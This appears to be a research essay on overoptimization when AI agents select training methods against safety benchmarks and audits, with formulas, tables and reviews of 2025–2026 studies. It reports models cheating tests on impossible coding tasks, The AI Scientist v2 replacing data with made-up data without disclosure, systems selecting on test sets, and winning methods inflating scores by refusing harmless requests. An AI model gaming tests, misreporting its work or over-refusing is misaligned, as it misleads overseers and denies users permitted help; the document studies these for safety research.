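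It would be a mistake to look up d = 6.0 on the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, because no single round goes beyond d = 1.9. With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve at d = 6.0 would predict a gold score well below that of a random pick. If the proxy's errors come from individual parts, each round is exposed only to the mild errors found in the top 1% of versions. If they come from unusual combinations of parts, the danger is much greater, because the search puts all ten parts in their top 1%. Only one unselected method in 10²⁰ would have that combination, so a pool of 1,000 complete methods would almost certainly not contain one.

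### Rounds with a new proxy

Rounds can also reduce overoptimization if the proxy changes between them. Gao and colleagues analyse reinforcement learning in which researchers periodically collect fresh human feedback and train a new reward model on it. For a single round, their fitted gold score is d(α − β log d). If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\left(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k\right)$$

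The new proxies therefore add βd log k to the final gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, the gold score rises by 5.4 with one round and by 8.2 with four.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so four rounds of 2.5 make 10. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how the KL divergence grew in their reinforcement learning runs. That assumption fails when each round settles a separate part of a method. The KL divergences then add up instead of the distances, so ten rounds of d = 1.9 make 6.0, not 19. The formula must also fail for large k, since it implies that k rounds can raise the peak gold score k-fold. Even where the formula holds, new proxies don't reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which is already part of α.

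Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a small language model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores and labeled new pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. Most proxies had 70 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed above that level when each round restarted from the original model. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

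The best results came from training each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far, so part of the improvement came from having more data. But proxies that used only the newest labels also did far better than the first proxy, which suggests that fresh labels help even when the amount of data stays the same.

When each round instead continued from the last one's model, the KL divergence kept accumulating, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula also assumes that every round starts where the last one ended, so this result could count against it. But the formula helps most when rounds are short, and Wolf and colleagues ran each round for a fixed 6,000 steps, long enough for some models to overoptimize badly. For the same reason, a research team could replace the metric before the search has exploited it, or start a new search instead of refining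 a winner that came from a flawed metric.

Adding fresh items to a safety benchmark isn't enough to reduce mismatch. People also have to examine the latest winners, find where the scores were misleading and change the metric. Even that can't correct errors in their own judgment. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

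### Filtering, searching and training

Alignment researchers have debated an example that distinguishes two ways of using a safety test. In it, a lab has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and 10% of them work. The lab's test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models and 9 of those pass, while 90 produce misaligned models and 9 of those also pass. If the lab tries random ideas until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

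Suppose the lab instead rewards the model during training for passing the test. Assume that every misaligned model that fails has a near neighbour that is just as misaligned but passes. Training may then move the failing model to that neighbour. In that case, every model would pass and only 10% would be aligned, the same share as with no test. This outcome isn't certain, because it depends on the path training takes.

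Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving far from the original model didn't measurably raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Filtering avoids the problem because it never changes a model in response to the test. Its KL divergence is log(1/0.18), or 1.7 nats, no matter how many models are tried before one passes. Best-of-n also leaves the candidates unchanged, but it picks the highest score instead of stopping at the first one that is good enough. In the earlier example, the top 0.001% of candidates by proxy score are bad. A filter that accepts the top 18% returns a bad candidate about once in 18,000 searches, while best-of-n with n = 100,000 returns one 63% of the time.

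Hill-climbing, in which a team modifies its best method so far and keeps the changes that raise the score, is closer to training. Some changes fix the problem and others only hide it from the test. To see how much this matters, suppose that after every failure the lab patches the failed model with probability h, so that it passes without becoming any more or less aligned. Otherwise the lab tries a new idea. The chance that the model it ends up with is aligned is then

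$$\frac{0.09 + 0.01h}{0.18 + 0.82h}$$

| Failures the lab patches | Chance that the final model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0% (pure filtering) | 50% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% (like training on the test) | 10% |

A few cosmetic fixes do a lot of damage, because most ideas fail and each failure gives the lab another chance to patch. This calculation leaves out the genuine improvements that real hill-climbing finds. Hill-climbing also provides far less feedback than training does, since the team sees one score per try while training adjusts a model's parameters thousands of times. Telling the team only whether a try beat the current best, which is one bit, limits the feedback further.

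Even pure filtering can work less well than the example suggests. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. The ideas may also succeed or fail together because the same people thought of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole list rests on a sound approach. If it does, 20% of the ideas work, and if it doesn't, none do. On average 10% still work, but filtering now ends with an aligned model only 35% of the time. The chance that a passing model is aligned also now depends on how many models failed before it. It is 50% if the first model passes, but only 19% if the first pass comes after ten failures.

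Some researchers reply that training on a test can still be the better choice. Bayes' rule shows when:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

Training on the test usually lowers the first factor on the right, because more misaligned models pass, but it may raise the second. In the example, filtering multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 9, which gives even odds that a model that passes is aligned. If training makes the test useless but produces aligned models 60% of the time, the lab is better off than with filtering alone. If training only lowers the first factor from 9 to 3, it is better than filtering alone when it produces aligned models more than 25% of the time.

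That is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake good behaviour and its values may still be easy to change. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post about using monitors of a model's written reasoning in training, argues that training against proxies for desired behaviour can help produce it. It notes that current language models already seem fairly aligned in some important ways. Filtering can also take more compute than a lab has. In the example, it takes 5.6 complete training runs on average, and a lab with enough compute for only one has an 82% chance of ending up with a model that fails. Such a lab may do better to use small runs to find out which ideas work.

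These arguments show why a team needs at least one good test that it doesn't train on. Once every model passes a test it trains on, the team can no longer use that test to tell whether training made the models safer or only better at passing. It's still unclear which approach is better in general, since nobody knows the base rates or how much training on a particular test would change them.

### Candidates that aim at the metric

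If one method in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the benchmark, the best of 150 methods exploits it at most 0.15% of the time. This low rate depends on the proposer not trying to exploit the flaw. Suppose an agent has read the scoring code and proposes such a method once in a hundred tries. If exploiting the flaw guarantees the top score, the best of 150 exploits it 78% of the time.

Raising the frequency of these methods from one in 100,000 to one in 100, with everything else kept in proportion, adds only 0.06 nats of KL divergence. The formula for best-of-150 still gives 4.0 nats, because it measures the distance from whatever the agent now proposes. That base distribution now depends on the score, so a curve fitted to candidates generated independently of the score no longer applies.

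Training that rewards high scores can be enough to make an agent behave like this, even without a hidden plan. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give this figure in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), where they argue that automated research could make a dangerous model look safe even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

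Researchers must rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply about behaviour in real use. These judgments have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic mistakes in them. If developers train research agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

In an invented example, an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training then reduces each kind by the share that reviewers catch.

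| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 45 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 50 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 50 | 41 |

The reviewers see an 82% drop in errors, but the number of errors they miss falls by only 18%. Best-of-n produces the same kind of gap between proxy and gold score, with the reviewers as the proxy here. The work has still improved. For it to get worse, training would have to turn obvious errors into subtle ones instead of removing them. If half of the 45 obvious errors that disappeared had become subtle ones, reviewers would miss 61 errors, more than before training. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often agents learn to hide a mistake instead of avoiding it.

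Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect errors that are hard to find. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Copies of one agent share their blind spots. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it can be as high as 10% if they rest on the same assumption. And if agents begin to design safety metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect all later work that optimizes it.

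Carlsmith is more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He argues that much experimental alignment research looks like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science usually corrects its mistakes where hypotheses are easy to test, but they doubt alignment can rely on this, because researchers might discover a mistake by observing a misaligned model already in use. Carlsmith also thinks some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than research in other fields.

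For a search over training methods, both views are partly right. Another team can retrain the winning model, run it on fresh items and inspect the code, which should expose lucky scores and many kinds of cheating. It is much harder to check whether the benchmark measures the right thing, and the warning is more convincing there. But Bowkis and colleagues don't show that automated research contains more undetected errors than human research, which they acknowledge has them too. They propose experiments that could help find out, such as having one group of agents hide errors in a set of papers while another group, working with people, tries to find them.

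### Steeper and flatter curves

Selection in rounds gives a steeper curve than independent draws when the gap between proxy and gold score is plotted against the logarithm of the number of tries, because each try adds more selection pressure. It also raises the gold score faster, at least until the search reaches combinations that the proxy misjudges. Cosmetic fixes and methods that aim at the metric also steepen the curve, but they raise only the proxy score, so the gold score can start to fall after just a few tries.

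A fixed pass mark flattens the curve because the search ends at the first candidate that passes. The curve also flattens when new proxies are built from fresh judgments of the latest winners.

An automated search that maximizes its score on a fixed benchmark has neither safeguard. The forecast that assumes independent draws will probably be too low if the search's agents make good use of the scores they see, but it will be too high if they make little use of them and mostly produce near-copies with the same errors.

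## How much ML research agents overfit their validation scores

Machine-learning research allows a check on these forecasts because a task can include a hidden test set that the search never uses. An agent tries one model after another and compares their scores on a validation set. The experimenters then score the chosen model on the test set. The validation score is the proxy score, and the test score is the gold score. If the search has partly selected for luck, the test score will be lower than the validation score. Researchers call this overfitting the validation set.

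Researchers worried about overfitting to test sets long before they used AI agents. Textbooks recommend using a test set only once, but researchers have reused the same image benchmarks for years, planning each experiment based on the last result. Bertran and colleagues describe two studies from 2019 that checked whether such reuse leads to overfitting. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over, so repeated selection was probably not the main cause of the drop. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public leaderboards of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, which entrants could consult while they worked, with the final rankings on separate data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

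### Passing a method through 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues suspect that reusing a validation set causes so little overfitting because successful methods have short descriptions. If a few words are enough to specify a method, it can't contain much information about the particular items in the validation set. This idea can be tested with agents because, unlike a human researcher who can't forget the scores they have seen, a new copy of an agent has no information about earlier scores beyond what its prompt contains.

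The experiment used Claude Opus in three roles. Over up to several hundred rounds, an explorer edited a training script, trained models and received a validation score for each. A compressor read the explorer's logs and described its method in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A reproducer then had to train a model from this description and the training data, without the validation set or any of the explorer's code. One description for a sentiment task named little more than a small pretrained language model, an optimizer, a learning rate and a batch size.

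The eight datasets ranged from census records and gene expression to image recognition and language modelling. The explorers reached a new best validation score 41 times. With 32 tokens, the reproducers came within 5% of the new best score or beat it in 38 cases, and the three failures were all in image recognition. The count was the same with 64 tokens. For one language model with about 30 unusual design choices, even 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at eight.

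The 5% margin is lenient. On the sentiment task, reproducers with a blank prompt were 91.1% accurate on held-out data. Searches reached about 94.3%, and 5% below that is 89.5%, so a blank prompt would have passed. The gene expression task gives better evidence because a blank prompt led to 62% accuracy and a search to about 75%, and the reproducers passed every time.

A short description also guarantees a limit on overfitting, because the number of possible 32-token prompts is limited. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the guaranteed limit is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose, since it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. It also applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

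### One bit of feedback per try

The second experiment gives a much better guarantee by telling the explorer only whether each new model beat the best one so far. Bertran and colleagues call this a ladder mechanism, after Blum and Hardt's 2015 proposal for competition leaderboards, which released a rounded score whenever someone set a new best. On all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as explorers who saw full scores, or slightly better, so that one bit evidently contained most of the useful information.

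The earlier guarantee for a fixed list of methods covers adaptive search only if n counts every method within reach, and one-bit feedback keeps that count manageable. Apart from the training data and chance, the explorer's next model depends only on the string of answers so far. The first model always counts as an improvement, so in a search of T queries, at most

$$\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

different strings can lead to the j-th improvement. For the seventh improvement in 50 queries, that is about 14 million. Bertran and colleagues accept a 5% chance of failure and divide it equally among seven possible improvements. With 5,000 items, the maximum error is then

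$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2 \times 14{,}000{,}000 \,/\, (0.05/7)\right)}{2 \times 5{,}000}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 percentage points. The limits of 50 queries and seven improvements must be fixed before the search starts.

The table shows how much the maximum error depends on the type of feedback, using the same counting argument for 50 models and 5,000 pass/fail items.

| What the search sees | Maximum error (points) |
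|---|---|
| Nothing, because all 50 models are fixed in advance | 2.8 |
| One bit per try, at most seven improvements | 4.7 |
| One bit per try, any number of improvements | 6.1 |
| The exact score of every try | 20.5 |

The last row is so high because it has to cover an agent that uses every digit of every score to work out the answers to individual items. Ordinary research doesn't come close to this, because agents mostly choose between approaches whose real differences are large enough to detect from a yes-or-no answer. Bertran and colleagues also cite 2019 work by Mania and colleagues, which found that submitted models tend to make very similar predictions. Such models share most of their luck on the validation set, so selecting among them inflates the score less.

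On the five classification datasets, a tighter version of the one-bit guarantee allowed errors of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Validation and held-out accuracy actually differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. A difference of 1.9 is more than a random split would usually produce on sets this large, so one search may have overfitted slightly.

The forecast for independent tries also gives small gaps here, because the validation sets were large. At 94% accuracy on 5,000 items, the standard error is 0.34 points, and the best of 300 equally good models would score only about one point above its true accuracy. With 200 items, as in the earlier forecast for safety benchmarks, the same search would inflate the score by almost five points, and the one-bit guarantee would widen from 4.7 points to 23.5. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that a search on a small benchmark is equally harmless.

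### Agents that had the validation data

The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues encouraged it. The researchers let explorer agents read the validation items and labels and told them to maximize validation accuracy by any means. On some tasks, the researchers also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score.

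The explorers overfit mainly by training on the validation data, which is a different problem from picking the luckiest of many valid scores. The advantage disappeared when a reproducer had only a description of the method. Even with a 128-token description, reproducers fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64. Asking a fresh agent to repeat the winning method is therefore a good test for this kind of cheating. It would be less useful against a method that exploits a flaw in the metric, since a rule like "refuse every request that mentions a weapon" fits easily into a 32-token description.

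An agent can also overfit without such instructions if the validation set is small enough. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from 32 of them. It had the results of six models and could revise its method after seeing each validation error. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One hidden model is a small test, but the agent had clearly fitted its method to the six models without getting any better at the task.

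### Choosing which solution to submit

In the benchmark MLE-bench, agents enter past Kaggle competitions and often have to design their own validation. They may produce many solutions but see no test scores, so they usually submit the one with the best validation score. An earlier study, cited in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), found that submitting the solution with the highest test score instead would raise the share of runs that win a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

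This selection gap differs from the shortfall in the winner's score because it compares two solutions on the same test set. It also overstates what better selection could achieve. The highest of many test scores is partly due to luck, so there would be a gap even if all the solutions were equally good.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared several ways of using 24 hours on 29 of the competitions. The figures are the average percentage of human entries that the agent beat.

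| How the agent searched | Own choice | Perfect choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts (best-of-n) | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Tree search that balances new and proven solutions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Always improving the best solution so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Always improving the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

Independent attempts produced solutions almost as good as those from the continuous session, but the agent was much worse at picking them out. The gap was smaller for searches that built on earlier results, even though these can apply more selection pressure. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this is because each independent attempt designs its own validation split. The harness then compares scores from different splits, whereas a single session can keep using the same one.

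The follow-up experiments only partly support this. With a 12-hour budget, starting every attempt from a shared baseline cut the gap from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the score under perfect choice also fell, from 68.0 to 63.3, and the submitted solutions were no better than before. A fixed, hidden validation split should also have made the scores comparable, yet it left a gap of 4.5 points. The uncertainty range for that gap overlaps with those for the other two, so these results are inconclusive. Solutions from one session may also be more alike, in which case choosing the wrong one lowers the score less.

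### When the scoring is at fault

Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a larger effect when they stopped letting the agents score their own work. When the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, test performance peaked early and then declined as the search continued. This pattern looks just like overoptimization, and earlier researchers had attributed it to overfitting.

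When the team fixed one split for each task, hid its labels and scored every solution in a separate environment, the decline disappeared. The agents' average percentile among human entrants was 71.8 after 24 hours, compared with 56.8 under the old scoring, and 76.0 after 72 hours, compared with 56.3. (The paper's text reports slightly smaller gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points.) The agents still scored about four points below what perfect choice would have achieved.

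The new protocol also set aside a second hidden set for choosing the final solution, but choosing by the scores that had guided the search worked almost as well. The agents therefore hadn't overfitted those scores much, even after three days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy scoring caused the earlier decline. A lucky split or a bug gives a poor solution a high score, and the search then builds on it. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data split. Heavy-tailed errors like this one can cancel all the gains from selection. Because the protocol changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

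Building on earlier results still helped once the scoring was reliable. Agents that started afresh each time reached 65.2 after 72 hours, nearly 11 points below those that shared and refined their solutions. This fits the earlier prediction that selection in rounds can produce more real progress than independent draws.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also kept validation and testing out of the agents' control. Six research agents worked on 18 machine-learning problems, including privacy, fairness and robustness, in 324 runs of 100 steps each. On a scale where 1 is the full range of each task's metric, the agents improved test scores by 0.13 to 0.19 on average. The average gap between validation and test improvement was 0.025 to 0.045. This gap is an absolute difference, so it also counts runs in which the test improvement was larger. Even if validation had overstated the improvement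 in every run, the agents would have lost only 11% to 23% of their apparent gains.

Some automated systems have no clean test score. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that run experiments and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system's selection step five finished experiments to choose from. At first, the experiment with the best training and validation results also had the best test result. They then reversed the test results and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

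Both systems changed their choices after the reversal. Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with the best training and validation results in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82% to 31.5%. After the reversal, it picked the experiment that was worst on everything except the test in 49% of trials. Both systems therefore use the test set for selection and then report the winner's test score. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes the same mistake in ordinary software, an automated machine learning program that scores every candidate on the test data and prints the highest result.

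With five candidates and 10,000 test items, as in this experiment, luck would add only about half a percentage point to the winning score. Luo and colleagues found a much more damaging fault in the same systems in another experiment, where they gave 20% or 30% of the test items wrong labels so that no legitimate method should score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. It often replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it made up, and its papers did not always mention this. These systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently.

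Reading the paper is not enough to catch such problems. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect selection on test results, it was right 53.5% of the time from the paper alone, where guessing would give 50%, and 70% of the time with the logs and code.

### What a hidden test set can't reveal

For a safety benchmark with thousands of items and scoring that the agents can't alter, these results suggest that sampling error will account for only a small part of the winner's apparent gain. They don't show that mismatch is also small, because in nearly all of these experiments the validation and test items come from the same source and are scored with the same metric. A flaw in the metric raises both scores, so it doesn't appear in the gap between them. In the earlier example with 5,000 items, a hidden test set of the same kind would reveal the 0.3 points of the winner's lead that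 came from sampling error, but none of the 4.7 that came from mismatch.

Researchers can measure mismatch when the test data resemble the intended use more closely than the validation data do. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) includes such a case, the Hydrophobic Core dataset, in which every deployment variant is fitter than the fittest training variant. The best model for deployment was four times as wide as the one selected on validation data and used about twice the learning rate. More validation data from the training range would not have helped to find it, because none of those data resemble the deployment data.

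## What happened when agents selected methods on safety benchmarks

In their August 2026 study of automated alignment research, Chen and colleagues checked the winning methods on a different benchmark and in open-ended audits, which let them look for mismatch as well as sampling error.

### Ten searches for safer models

For each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model. Each agent read the shared leaderboard and forum, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents knew which benchmarks would count but never saw the test items.

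The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, measured by the geometric mean over their benchmarks.

| Misbehaviour | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best | What the held-out benchmark tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | A model that uses tools |
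| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | Another family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Scenes with two people |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | European data-protection rules |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Other games from the same collection |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | Users who push back over several turns |

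Reward hacking here means exploiting a flawed objective instead of doing what the user wants. The counts come from the study's charts and add up to slightly more than the 1,601 methods reported in its text.

In all ten cases, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no real effect, this would happen in about one in a thousand studies, so at least some of the improvement is real. But beating an untrained model is a weak test, and it doesn't show how much of each winning score was inflated.

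Instruction-following scores also fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. Every method had to pass tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, but a model failed only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 items per test, a model could drop by up to roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. The original abstract described the methods as preserving general capability. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), claims only that they "largely" preserve it.

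Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents had many more tries. They tested between 44 and 221 methods per problem, while people submitted between one and seven ideas. If every idea and method had the same chance of coming first, the agents would still win all seven comparisons about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas. They also warn that the agents' result is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 scores. Anthropic nevertheless reports the agents' 85% on deception alongside 20% for human researchers, although the 20% is the average of six proposals and the 85% is an average over the best methods from several runs.

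Trying more methods did not make up for having a limited range to choose from. In a separate sycophancy test, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The agents could build any training data, and they proposed more methods than in any of the comparison runs, but their best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. When the researchers also let them train the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself, the best result rose to 18.7%. With no restrictions, it was 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

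### Petri as an independent check

Petri's auditor, the model that conducts the conversation, receives a description of the misbehaviour and writes a new scenario to provoke it. In this study, each conversation lasted one, three or five turns. On the judge's scale from 1 (safe) to 10, a clear refusal of a jailbreak scored 1, partial help with the harmful request scored 5 to 7, and concrete, usable help scored 8 or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge.

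For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues audited whichever of the leading methods on the leaderboard had the best held-out score. The chosen method made the model safer at almost every conversation length, and the improvement carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Nobody had used these audits to choose a method, so they can serve as gold scores free of the optimizer's curse.

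The audits are still imperfect. The researchers told the auditor to provoke the same behaviour that the benchmarks measure, so a mistaken definition of deception, for example, would affect both. The auditor, the judge and the agents that designed the methods are also all Claude models, so they may share blind spots.

### From leaderboard rank to number of draws

The audits at four ranks of the leaderboard are the closest thing to a measured overoptimization curve for research methods. They covered deception and prompt injection, and each lasted three turns. The ranking included every method that passed the capability tests and scored above zero. Lower scores are safer.

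| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the 50th percentile | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmark scores carry some information, since methods near the bottom did much worse in the audits than those in the middle. The weakest deception method left the model less honest than no training did. Above the middle, however, audit scores barely changed as benchmark scores rose.

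These ranks correspond to numbers of draws. On average, the best of n independent draws beats a fraction n/(n+1) of the base distribution, so a single draw averages the 50th percentile and the best of 100 averages about the 99th. On this reading, going from one typical method to the best of 100 improved the prompt-injection audit by 0.4 points but didn't improve the deception audit. Matching ranks to draws this way is an inference that Chen and colleagues don't make.

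It also slightly understates what selection achieved. Overoptimization curves start from the average candidate, and here the average is worse than the median because the weakest methods are so bad. Linear interpolation between the four measured ranks gives a rough audit score for every rank, and averaging these scores over the ranks that best-of-n would pick gives a rough curve.

| n | Distance d | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
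|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the first three draws, which are usually enough to avoid a bad method. Three draws would give only about half the gain of a hundred draws on the quadratic curve with the invented constants used earlier. Neither audit shows a clear decline at the top, so there is no sign that selection on these benchmarks did harm.

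The evidence is limited because it covers only two kinds of misbehaviour, with one method at each rank. On deception, the confidence intervals are consistent with the winner being anywhere from about 0.7 points safer than the median method to about 1.1 points less safe. These intervals reflect only the noise in the audits, and another method at the same rank might have behaved quite differently.

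The methods weren't independent draws either, because the agents built on each other's results. Across the ten searches, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. A method from the middle of the leaderboard may therefore be the result of several rounds of selection. Some of the large improvement from the untrained model to the median method could come from that selection and some from the agents' first ideas, and this comparison can't separate the two.

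Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the flat top but didn't test them against each other. The benchmarks may have a ceiling, beyond which better scores no longer reflect anything the audits measure. The small models may not be able to become much safer in half an hour of training. Or audit scores may improve with the logarithm of the benchmark score, in which case they would still be rising but look flat on a linear axis.

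The models themselves may be the limit on prompt injection, where the winner's score of 2.1 is close to the best possible score of 1. On deception the winner scored 5.7, so the benchmarks seem more likely to be the limit there, especially since all three that the agents optimized were parts of one dataset, MASK. Sampling error would also flatten the top, because some of the winner's lead over the median method is luck.

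Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy and power-seeking searches but allowed only methods that a judge model rated as novel. On sycophancy, the new winner closed 34% of the benchmark gap, compared with 23% for the ordinary winner. It did worse in the audits, though, and was only slightly safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, both winners closed 41% of the gap, but the novel one was far safer in the audits. One search of each kind is too few to tell us much about the value of novelty, but the power-seeking result shows that two methods with the same benchmark score can produce models that behave very differently.

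### Selecting on one benchmark

Chen and colleagues also scored one team of agents on a single benchmark instead of a combination of several. The benchmark was Open Prompt Injection, which tests hidden instructions in text. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap on two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had not optimized for, so it did worse than the untrained model on the first. It would have scored zero in the main study.

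Sampling error can't explain a difference of about 70 points or more, since it accounted for only about five points of the winner's lead in the earlier forecast for 150 methods and 200 test items. The agents never saw the test items, so they couldn't have memorized them. Nearly all of the difference must therefore come from mismatch, meaning that the method fixed something specific to one benchmark.

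The study's chart, but not its text, shows that the same winner closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark in which a model uses tools. The method was useful beyond the benchmark used to select it. But a single held-out benchmark can also mislead, because a team that tested the method only on InjecAgent would have concluded that it worked almost as well everywhere.

The larger jailbreak experiment, which scored 453 methods, gave a similar result. Each of three eight-agent teams optimized for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winning method on the other two jailbreak benchmarks and on how many harmless requests the model still answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change from the untrained model across these three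 measures was within 0.03 of zero for every team. For each winning method, one measure improved and two got worse, so results fell on at least one of the jailbreak benchmarks its team hadn't optimized for.

Many methods raised their scores by making the model refuse more. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed the check on needless refusals closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. On HarmBench, the figures were 80.1% and 28.6%. The worst rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, well below the 58% required to pass. Without the check, picking the highest score would have favoured models that refuse almost everything.

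### When the audit became the target

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues let an agent optimize the Petri score itself. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. The agent tested over 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score across the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72% of the gap.

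The real difference is probably larger than seven points, because 65% is the highest of many noisy scores and the 72% did not come from that search. A bigger problem is that using the audit as the proxy score leaves no gold score. The agent may have made the model safer, or it may have found what raises scores from this auditor and judge. Chen and colleagues report no result for the winning solution on a measure that the search didn't use.

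Two searches, each a week long, also used Petri as the target on larger open-weight models, this time with twelve agents and ten kinds of harm. A model failed if it refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained model did. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents submitted 340 versions that could be scored. The winner closed 21.6% of the gap. Every version that scored higher failed the refusal check, including the top one, which closed 48.0%.

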